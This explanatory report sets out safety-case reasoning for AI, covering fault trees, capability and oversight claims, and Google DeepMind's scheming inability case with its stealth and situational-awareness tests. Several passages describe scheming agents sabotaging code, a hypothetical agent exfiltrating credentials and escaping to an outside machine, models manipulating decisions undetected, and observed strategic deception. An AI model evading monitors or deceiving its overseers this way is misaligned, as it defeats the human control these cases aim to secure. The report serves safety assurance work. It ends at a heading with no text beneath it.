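# Safety Case Arguments for Ruling Out Joint Failures of Capability and Oversight

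## What is a safety case, and what is a joint failure of capability and oversight?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which expects the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The use and the setting matter for AI because the same model may be harmless as a chatbot on a public website but dangerous with write access to a company's code. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail have long written safety cases, and since 2024 researchers, governments and AI developers have been adapting the method to advanced AI systems.

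A joint failure occurs when an AI system is capable of serious harm and lacks effective oversight in the same setting and at the same time. Many safety cases for advanced AI are arguments that this will not happen. This is a more modest claim than harmlessness, because it allows that the system may be capable of serious harm in some settings and that the people and tools watching it will sometimes fail.

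### Where the method comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following rules about product design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could comply with the rules without examining the safety of its own system as a whole. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that its system is safe, and reviewers presume that it is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars.

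Safety cases are appealing for AI because nobody can yet list design rules that would make a highly capable model safe, and because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. A safety case lets developers choose their methods but requires them to explain why those methods are sufficient. Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in its early plans for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case with "red team validation" (testing by people who try to break the safeguards) among its measures.

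Researchers disagree about whether the method works for AI. Traditional safety cases concern systems that engineers built to a specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model in ways the company using it cannot control. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the practice. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, whereas AI developers typically begin the safety case at deployment and report that tests found nothing wrong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider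 them effective.

### The parts of a safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to speed up its product development with an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and submits changes to software. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. The draft supports a decision RobotCorp would make before deployment, about whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. It does not show that the agent is safe to deploy, but it is detailed enough to show how the parts of a safety case fit together.

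The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that the agent helped to write. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns a model open to the public and sets its threshold at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Both thresholds are choices about how much risk to tolerate, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for theirs as an open weakness.

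A hierarchy of smaller claims supports the top claim. This hierarchy is often written in claims-arguments-evidence notation. An alternative, goal structuring notation, presents similar content as a flow chart of goals and strategies. The table shows one claim from the coding-agent example. RobotCorp's safeguards are hypothetical, so the trial in the table is too.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
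| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | One version of the model, with fixed tools and permissions, for three months |
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | Code monitoring catches sabotaged changes before they reach a robot |
| Argument | The reasoning that links evidence or smaller claims to the claim | A monitor that catches planted sabotage will also catch the agent's own |
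| Evidence | A result or record that establishes a fact | A trial in which engineers planted sabotaged changes and counted the alarms |
| Defeater | A specific doubt that would undermine one of the other parts | The agent may hide sabotage better than the engineers did |

Much of the work in a safety case is splitting a large claim into smaller ones that together still cover it. Barrett and colleagues divide their 1 in 10,000 risk equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not, giving each 1 in 20,000. They then divide the second share equally between honest mistakes by the agent and scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues an aim at odds with the company's. Scheming therefore gets 1 in 40,000. It could do damage through the product code or through direct action on RobotCorp's own systems. The draft sets no shares for these two routes, but its claim about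 product code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, leaving nothing for direct action. Readers could easily have missed this gap if the case had been written as ordinary prose.

Reviewers can record such problems as defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater's relation to an argument with a hazard's relation to a system. In its method, a doubt that nobody has investigated leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with the claims that depend on it, up to the top claim. The developer can refute the doubt. If the doubt is sound, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and others, 2025) applies the same rule to AI, treating a case as incomplete until every defeater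 has been dismissed or accepted.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies doubts, or defeaters, by the part of the case they attack. Rebutting defeaters give reasons to think a claim is false, undermining defeaters cast doubt on evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack an inference. Finding a sabotaged change in a robot that had already shipped would rebut the claim in the table. An error in counting the alarms would undermine the evidence. The doubt in the table's last row undercuts the inference, because the trial could be accurate in every detail and still reveal little about a more skilful saboteur.

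Some of the most damaging doubts are about possibilities that nobody listed. When Barrett and colleagues compared their draft with official British guidance on human insiders, they noticed that the draft left out the possibility of an agent exerting a malign influence on employees. More testing of the code monitor would not have exposed this omission.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that AI systems are safe into four categories, each suited to more powerful systems than the one before.

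In an *inability* argument, the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support this, a red team works out how the system might cause the harm and designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer then trains the system on these tasks and shows that it still fails. RobotCorp would have to show that the agent could not write effective sabotage even if nobody read its code.

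A *control* argument relies on measures in the environment to prevent the harm, even if the agent could cause it in an unrestricted setting. The red team looks for ways past those measures. The agent's capability still matters, because a monitor that works against a clumsy agent may be useless against a subtle one.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer grants that the system could cause the harm despite the controls, so safety depends on the system consistently behaving well, in deployment as well as in tests. This is hard to establish because a rare input may trigger bad behaviour that never appeared in tests, and a system might behave well only until it has a better opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues expect that convincing arguments against these possibilities will require fundamental research.

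In the last kind of argument, *deference*, developers would rely on AI advisors to judge whether another system is safe, after showing that the advisors are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

In practice, inability and control arguments are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind published what it called an inability case about scheming, and Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse it for RobotCorp. They found that it assumed Google's internal oversight arrangements, which a customer does not acquire with the model, and concluded that one could fairly call it a control case. They also doubt that inability arguments will remain available for the most capable systems.

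A *capability claim* is the claim that the system cannot cause a particular harm in a given setting. An *oversight claim* is the claim that harmful actions in that setting would be noticed and stopped in time. A developer who relies on both claims needs separate evidence for each.

### The hazard as a combination of conditions

An AI system can cause deliberate harm only if it is capable of the harm, it attempts it, and nobody notices and stops it in time. Security specialists analyse human insiders similarly. The British guidance that Barrett and colleagues consulted lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the precursors of malign behaviour, and much of an insider's opportunity comes from weak oversight.

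"Oversight" covers several different safeguards. Monitoring checks what the agent does, usually with software, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Human review leaves a decision to a person, such as an engineer who must approve each change before it is added to the product. Containment uses technical means to limit what the agent can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or withholding permission to alter the released code. A working sandbox blocks an action even if nobody notices the attempt, while a monitor may only record the damage unless a quick response follows its alarm.

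Engineers represent combinations like these with fault trees, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with an AND gate if all must be present or an OR gate if any one is enough. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which includes fault trees, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success had put NASA off such methods, and it returned to them only after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

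A simple tree for the coding agent has as its top event that sabotaged code from the agent makes a robot injure someone. Assume that an engineer's refusal, or an alarm raised in time, always blocks a change. An AND gate then joins three conditions:

- **Capability (C):** the agent can write a change that makes a robot dangerous.
- **Attempt (A):** the agent submits such a change.
- **Oversight failure:** the change gets through, by either of two routes under an OR gate.
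  - The reviewer approves it (R), and the monitor either misses it (M) or raises the alarm too late (L).
  - Containment fails (B), and the agent inserts the change by a route that neither the monitor nor the reviewer covers.

In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the top event is

C ∧ A ∧ [(R ∧ (M ∨ L)) ∨ B].

Multiplying out the brackets gives three separate ways for the injury to happen:

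(C ∧ A ∧ R ∧ M) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ R ∧ L) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B).

Each bracket is a cut set. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes cut sets as combinations of basic events that make the top event true. A cut set is *minimal* if removing any one condition leaves a set that no longer suffices for the harm. Minimal cut sets can differ in size. The one that involves failed containment has three conditions, and the other two have four.

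To rule out the injury, a developer has to break every minimal cut set, and removing one condition from a set is enough to break it. A flawless reviewer would remove R and so break the first two sets, but the route around the review would remain open. Capability and attempt appear in all three sets, which explains much of the appeal of inability and trustworthiness arguments, since either one would break every set if it succeeded. RobotCorp's draft also proposes physical controls on the robots to prevent injury even after bad code has reached the product. The failure of these controls would be an additional condition in every set. A developer may also be able to rule out a whole combination of conditions without knowing which one is absent.

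Barrett and colleagues say little about the agent's motives. They assume that it is misaligned and will attempt sabotage, in effect treating A as true. Without A, each of the three sets contains a capable agent and some failure of oversight, which is the joint failure defined above. This cautious assumption probably overstates the risk from an agent that seldom or never attempts harm, but it means the developer does not have to prove the agent's good intentions, for which the evidence is weakest. It also limits the tree to deliberate harm. An agent can injure people by mistake, and RobotCorp leaves that danger to a separate case.

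Timing matters at two points in the tree. First, an agent may act faster than people can respond, even if its actions are visible. Barrett and colleagues rate this as a severe and unresolved defeater of their draft. Second, the evidence for the capability and oversight claims can stop describing the same system during a deployment, for example if a company tests its monitor against one model and then installs a stronger one. To prevent this, RobotCorp's draft says that the agent loses its right to merge code whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change, until the company has validated the new configuration.

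## How can an argument rule out a combination of failures without ruling out each one?

A joint failure needs two conditions at once: the system is capable of the harm (C), and oversight fails (F). Each condition is either present or absent, so there are four possible combinations, and only one of them is dangerous. To exclude that one, a developer has to show that at least one condition is absent. With ¬ for "not",

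¬(C ∧ F) is equivalent to ¬C ∨ ¬F.

This is one of De Morgan's laws. On the right-hand side, ¬C is the capability claim and ¬F is the oversight claim. The "or" is inclusive, so both claims may be true. The equivalence explains why a company might reasonably run a dangerous model under strict oversight, or a weak model under hardly any. It does not show how the company could know that one of the claims is true.

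### Four ways to support the claim

The most direct way to rule out a joint failure is to prove that one of the failures cannot happen. A developer who shows that the model cannot cause the harm needs no evidence about oversight, but the whole decision then rests on that one claim. Clymer and colleagues require the red team behind such an inability argument to be about as good as the system and its users at finding ways to cause harm. They still expect it to miss some, because users can add software around the model, known as scaffolding, that the red team never tried. If anyone shows that the model can cause the harm, the capability claim is false. Oversight might still prevent a joint failure, but the developer has collected no evidence that it would.

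A developer can also show that at least one claim holds without settling which. Suppose RobotCorp orders its coding agent to sabotage the product, leaves the monitor and the reviewer in place, and finds after hundreds of attempts that no sabotage got through. The agent may have been too clumsy, or the monitor may have been very good. Either explanation supports the conclusion that the two conditions do not occur together, though a single successful attack would refute it. Control arguments often have this form. One set of trials replaces two, but the trials must use the complete deployed configuration, and RobotCorp has to repeat them whenever it changes the model or the monitor. The conclusion also depends on the agent having tried its best.

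A joint failure can be impossible even when each failure is possible on its own. For example, the agent might be able to write effective sabotage only in changes longer than 50 lines, while the reviewer misses sabotage only in shorter ones. No change would then be both harmful and missed. RobotCorp would need to know both limits precisely to make this argument, and the argument would fail if the agent learned to write more compact sabotage.

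A company can also make oversight conditional on capability, so that a stated level of oversight is in force whenever a model reaches a stated capability threshold. "If C, then ¬F" is false only when C and F are both true, so it excludes exactly the joint failure. The company can also apply the rule in reverse, using only a model too weak to do the harm whenever the monitor is down.

The conditional form is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance whether future models will be dangerous. But the developer must show that models below the threshold cannot cause the harm, that tests will detect in time when a model crosses it, and that the promised oversight works against models above it. If a model crosses the threshold and runs for a week before the new oversight starts, the claim was false for that week, even if nothing bad happened.

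Google DeepMind uses an early alert threshold to cover the gap between tests, according to its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that such assumptions are hard to rely on because the developer is actively working to improve many of the underlying abilities to make the product more useful. The reviewers want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

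A conditional promise can also depend on several steps all working. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recalculate an example from Barrett and others about taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, staff have to update the safety case within another five days, and the company has to take the system offline within a day after that. In the original study, confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure is conditional on the previous steps succeeding, so multiplying them gives the confidence that all three will work, about 22%.

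Finally, a developer can admit that a joint failure might happen and argue that its probability is acceptably low. RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming is a bound of this kind. The developer needs to estimate how often each condition occurs and how the two are related, because it cannot simply multiply their probabilities if one cause can produce both. Years without an accident are weak evidence for such a low figure, and one accident would make it hard to believe without strictly contradicting it. A reviewer is more likely to refute the estimate by finding a shared cause it left out than by waiting for accidents.

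### The trap of scope

Capability and oversight both vary from one setting to another, which makes it easy to confuse two statements:

- **Setting by setting:** in every setting, the system is incapable or overseen.
- **Blanket:** the system is incapable in every setting, or it is overseen in every setting.

The blanket statement implies the setting-by-setting one, but the reverse is not true. For example, a company might use the same model in three settings. The harm is that the model, acting on its own, breaks into computers without permission. The last row of the table shows the public service again after an update.

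| Setting | Is the model capable of the harm? | Would oversight stop it? | Is joint failure ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sandbox | Yes, it can write and run attack code | Yes, the sandbox has no connection to other machines | Yes |
| Internal coding agent | Yes, it can run commands on the company network | Yes, a monitor blocks harmful commands | Yes |
| Public service, text only | No, it has no means of running code | No, nobody checks most conversations | Yes |
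| Public service with a new tool that runs code online | Yes | No | No |

Before the update, the setting-by-setting statement is true and the blanket statement is false, because the model is capable in two settings and unsupervised in the third. The setting-by-setting statement is weaker, but it is enough to rule out the joint failure. The update changes only the model's capability in the public service, where it is unsupervised, and the case fails. The sandbox and the internal monitor work as well as before, but they don't cover the public service. A company makes this mistake when it has good evidence of incapacity in one setting and good evidence of oversight in another, and concludes that it has covered every setting.

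A change on the oversight side can have the same effect. The external reviewers describe a hypothetical researcher who tests an agent in a sandbox but gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds credentials, sends them out and establishes itself on an outside machine. The table has no row for this setting. An argument made setting by setting would no longer hold there, but an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' strong sense would, because it covers any realistic setting.

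The list of settings therefore needs its own justification. When an argument splits a claim over different operating conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby require a separate claim that the parts are disjoint and complete. They point out that even an argument about two hazards needs three parts, one for each hazard alone and one for both together.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method of calculating confidence shows how an average can hide a part of the case that has no support. In their example, the three parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessor's confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. If confidence in the smallest part fell to zero, the average would still be 82.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by first checking the logic, a step that requires every part to hold.

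It can be hard even to list the rows for a published case. Google DeepMind says its Gemini case applies to "internal deployment", but the external reviewers could not tell whether this meant the AI laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell which teams would use the model or under what oversight.

A row can also be too coarse. In another of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding agent submits a change that includes new settings for how a cloud service handles traffic. A human reviewer approves it without noticing that the settings make an outage more likely, and the service later fails under ordinary load. The row "Internal coding agent: overseen" would have been accurate for most of the agent's code, but not for the settings that caused the outage.

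### Adding the attempt as a third condition

RobotCorp's draft assumes that the agent will attempt sabotage. A developer who drops this assumption can use the system's propensity, its tendency to attempt the harm when able to, as a third way out. If A stands for an attempt,

¬(C ∧ A ∧ F) is equivalent to ¬C ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬F.

There are now eight combinations, and still only one is dangerous. The updated public service in the table would be safe if the company could show that the model never tries to break into other computers, even though it could and nobody would stop it.

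Adding a condition about the model's propensity makes the combination of failures easier to argue against, but the argument becomes much harder to test. Testers can measure capability by asking a model to do its best, and oversight by planting attacks for the monitor to find. To measure propensity, they have to find out what the model does without being asked. The argument also depends on what the model does when it is both capable and unsupervised. Since testers are normally watching, even a long record of good behaviour in tests may be almost no help in predicting this.

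Doubt about a test's assumptions limits how much confidence the test can provide. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers software for an industrial protection system. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming the test demands are independent of each other and representative of real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure of those assumptions, the remaining doubt could roughly double, from 1% to 2%. For a model that may recognise tests, even 90% confidence in the assumptions could be too high. With the same formula, the total doubt at 90% could be nearly 11%, and further tests of the same kind could never bring it below 10%.

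Clymer and colleagues suggest two alternatives to running more and more tests. A developer could argue that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity, and then show that it is probably not faking. It could also look for the model's internal representation of whether an action is safe, and show that the model represents its own actions as harmless. Neither method is ready to support a safety case on its own.

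The argument still doesn't cover accidents, and neither did the coding agent's fault tree. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

### The objection to arguing with "or"

In its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that severe harm through scheming requires both exceptional stealth and situational awareness (the model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that the model lacks at least one of them. This disjunctive argument concerns two capabilities, but the same logic applies to capability and oversight.

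The external reviewers list this step among the case's departures from good claims-arguments-evidence practice, along with undefined terms and unresolved defeaters. They cite guidance that discourages disjunctive arguments because adequate confidence often requires both subclaims. Arguments in that tradition normally join the subclaims of a step with "and". Bloomfield and Rushby say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the subclaims must together entail the claim above them, or the reasoning has a gap.

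The reviewers also raise two doubts. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its instructions might supply the information it lacked. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or might not need to hide if the people around it supported what it was doing. The reviewers recommend changing the argument so that the developer would have to show that the model lacks both abilities.

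These doubts are serious, but they concern the premise that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. If that premise is true, showing that the model lacks at least one of them is enough, and the "or" is valid. If the model could do the harm with only one, the developer must show that it has neither. In two of the reviewers' own scenarios, the badly configured sandbox and the careless approval of a coding agent's change, they rate both abilities as helpful but unnecessary. Showing that the model lacked both would not rule out those accidents, so replacing "or" with "and" would not be enough to repair the case.

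Requiring a system to be both incapable of the harm and overseen would also be too strict. It would forbid every capable model, however good its oversight, and the purpose of oversight is to make such models safe to use. The notation can express "or", because Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 report, allow a single claim to be a disjunction. A developer can therefore write "the system is incapable or overseen" as one claim for each setting, and join the settings with "and". Each row of the table then needs its own evidence.

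The objection's concern about confidence still stands. The text-only public service already lacks oversight, so a single change to the model's tools is enough to cause the joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note in their 2024 paper that civil aviation has a rule against such fragility, under which no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure of an aircraft. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes linked to its automated MCAS system as an example of what can happen when engineers fail to deal with a fault in one sensor. Where the harm is severe, a company has good reason to establish both claims, even though the logic requires only one.

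### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers were using two separate arguments to support one conclusion, which they call a multi-legged argument, long before there were safety cases for language models. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about the software in its main protection system. The British Defence Standard 00-55 suggested one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. Each leg can compensate for weaknesses in the other, such as a mistaken specification in the proof or too little testing.

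In the two-legged arguments that Bloomfield and Littlewood analyse, assessors reject the claim if either leg gives grounds for rejecting it. This rule distinguishes them from disjunctive arguments, which they otherwise resemble. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly reject the reading "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". They say that each leg removes some of the possible concerns about the claim, and that both must be sound before anyone accepts it.

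The strict rule makes sense when both legs describe the same property. If software fails a test after being proved free of faults, the proof or its assumptions must be wrong. Capability and oversight are different properties, so discovering that a model is capable does not by itself show that its monitor is bad, but it can weaken the oversight claim if the developer tested the monitor only against less capable models. A developer who finds an unexpected capability should therefore re-examine the oversight evidence before relying on it.

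How much a second leg adds to an argument depends on whether both legs can fail for the same reason. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing provides 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code provides 90%. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the legs are sufficiently diverse and independent, overall confidence drops to 89.5%. This is lower than for testing alone because the calculation gives no credit to either leg if the assumption fails. In their 2024 paper, they are cautious for similar reasons about diverse components within a system. They say diversity almost certainly improves reliability, but it is very difficult to say by how much in a particular case.

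Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this question with a probabilistic model of one idealised system. Its software had passed every test, and engineers had verified it against its specification. In one plausible version of the model, adding the verification evidence to the test evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other versions, adding a second line of evidence reduced overall confidence even though that evidence was entirely favourable. They take no position on whether this would happen when real experts judge real systems.

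The legs in their model are linked because an error in the specification can mislead the verification and corrupt the standard by which engineers judge the test results. Capability and oversight evidence can share a similar weakness. If one red team's list of possible attacks determines both the capability tests and the attacks planted to test the monitor, neither set of tests will cover a method missing from the list.

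## What evidence shows that a system lacks the capability for harm?

Developers support the claim that a system lacks a harmful capability mostly with tests in which it fails at something the harm would require. Each test shows only what the system did on one occasion, but the claim covers everything it could do in deployment. An inability argument therefore has to get from the test results to the claim in several steps, each of which requires assumptions.

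### From a harm to a conclusion about deployment

The argument begins with a harm and works back to the capabilities that the harm requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one way to do this. The company looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, its staff studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Working with internal and outside experts, they estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. They then identified four skill areas that such attacks depend on.

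This step assumes that the developer has found every important path to the harm and that each capability on the list is necessary. If some path does not require one of these capabilities, a model can lack that capability and still be dangerous.

Next, the developer designs the proxy tasks, which any system able to cause the harm should also be able to do. If H is the harm, K the capability it requires and T success on the task, the argument has the form

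H ⇒ K ⇒ T, and therefore ¬T ⇒ ¬K ⇒ ¬H,

where "⇒" means "implies". It follows that a proxy task can be too hard. A model might fail an elaborate simulation and still manage the real thing, if the real thing is simpler. The most convincing evidence of inability is failure on an easy task that the harm could not do without.

Some capabilities are hard to test with the model alone. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills that a written exam cannot measure, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that the link between its tests and real-world risk is an open question for biological weapons. It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models or with the internet only. Such a trial measures the harm more directly, but it is slow, and when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro,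 the trial's results were for an earlier Gemini model.

A low score also has to reflect the model's best performance, which testers try to draw out through a process called elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, let it reason at length and repeat each task many times. In its cyber tests, Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that made it review its observations and check its strategy before every action. The model had 75 attempts at each challenge, and the company counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

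Even 75 failed attempts do not rule out a capability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of failing all 75. After 75 failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 4%. Whether that is low enough depends on the deployment, because an agent that handles thousands of jobs a day may get many chances unless its first failed attempt exposes it.

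The last step is to infer from tests of the model that the deployed system also lacks the capability. This assumes that the tested and deployed systems have the same version, tools and access, and that nobody will find a much better way of using the model before the next test. Developers add a safety margin in case these assumptions are wrong. When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level of capability, it says so and applies safeguards as a precaution. It initially did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis persuaded it that the model was below the critical level.

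The margin on a capability test can disappear within one generation of models. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google DeepMind's 12 hardest cyber challenges, each of which tests a single difficult step of an attack, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The company had expected these challenges to become inadequate and had prepared 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the new challenges from start to finish, and on that evidence the company placed it below the critical level.

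The new result supports a narrower conclusion than the old one. A model that cannot do the individual steps of an attack is little use to an attacker, but one that can do nearly all of them and cannot combine them may be very useful to a person who can combine them. Google DeepMind defines its critical level for cyber by how much a model helps attackers, so a model's failure to complete an attack without human help is only partial evidence that it is below that level.

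For scheming, it also matters which ability the system lacks. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme).

The vertical bar means "given that". A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the system cannot reason strategically about its situation and hide its aims. Balesni and colleagues call this scheming inability. Or the developer can argue for harm inability, where the last factor is small because a scheming system would be too weak to do serious damage even if no human tried to stop it. If the argument relied on humans trying to stop the system, it would be a control argument.

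### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) makes an unusually explicit inability case. It considers three ways a scheming model inside the company could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people towards bad decisions. Its argument, whose logic the previous section examined, is that such harm requires both stealth that matches the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

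The claim that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause harm rests on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The capability threshold therefore depends on the oversight. If nobody reads the code a model writes, the model needs hardly any stealth to sabotage that code, and a test showing that it falls short of the best human deceivers is not evidence that it lacks the capability for harm.

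The company tested the two capabilities separately, with eleven situational-awareness challenges and five stealth challenges. The awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular deployment and act on its conclusions. In one, the model's settings limit how much it can write at a time, and it can finish a longer task only by noticing the limit and changing it. In the stealth challenges, the model has to achieve an objective without arousing suspicion. In one of these, it works in customer support and could close more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

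Google DeepMind used these tests again for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, with four of the five stealth challenges. The model solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. Its results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did notably better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. The company concluded that neither generation had the skills needed to reach its first critical level for "instrumental reasoning". At that level, the company could no longer rule out that a model without further safeguards would significantly undermine human control.

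A score of 3 out of 11 doesn't clearly show that the capability is absent. The safety case treats each capability as present or absent, but a model may have some situational awareness and use it unreliably. The company also ran these tests on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It expected the final version to score about the same because its general capability tests had found no material change. That inference is reasonable, but applying the scores to the system that people used requires this additional assumption.

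Google DeepMind in effect relied on an inability claim when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The company describes this line of testing as exploratory and has not tied it to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

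### How strong the reviewers found the evidence

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case by six people from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had not worked on a safety case before. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write a case for their own product.

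The reviewers graded the evidence for each claim by asking whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio. The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlap. Instead, they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The table gives their grades for the main claims.

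| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good stand-in for the capability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the capability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The eleven awareness challenges provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them depend on the model realising that it cannot finish its task without changing a settings file. The reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the challenges because it gives up too soon or handles its tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Nearly all of the challenges take place in a single session, whereas an agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks.

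The reviewers found that only two of the stealth challenges meaningfully support the company's claim. One requires the model to conceal what it has done, and the other requires it to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A strategic challenge in the customer support setting is weaker evidence, because a model might do badly at it through poor planning. The decision sabotage test provides slight evidence against the claim, because models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

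Most of the doubt about deployment arises because a deployed system includes more than the model. The reviewers' own description of a deployed agent has eleven components, including its memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. Google DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. Some of the other components would make harm harder to cause, but others could make up for abilities that the model lacks on its own, as the previous section noted about its instructions. The reviewers recommend testing the complete agent or limiting the claim to the part that was tested.

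The "weak" grades do not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably capable of severe harm. Its test failures were what one would expect from an incapable model, but they were also fairly likely from a model whose capabilities the tests had missed. The reviewers think the shortcomings reflect the state of the field, and they praise Google DeepMind for stating its argument clearly enough to criticise.

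### Severe harm without stealth

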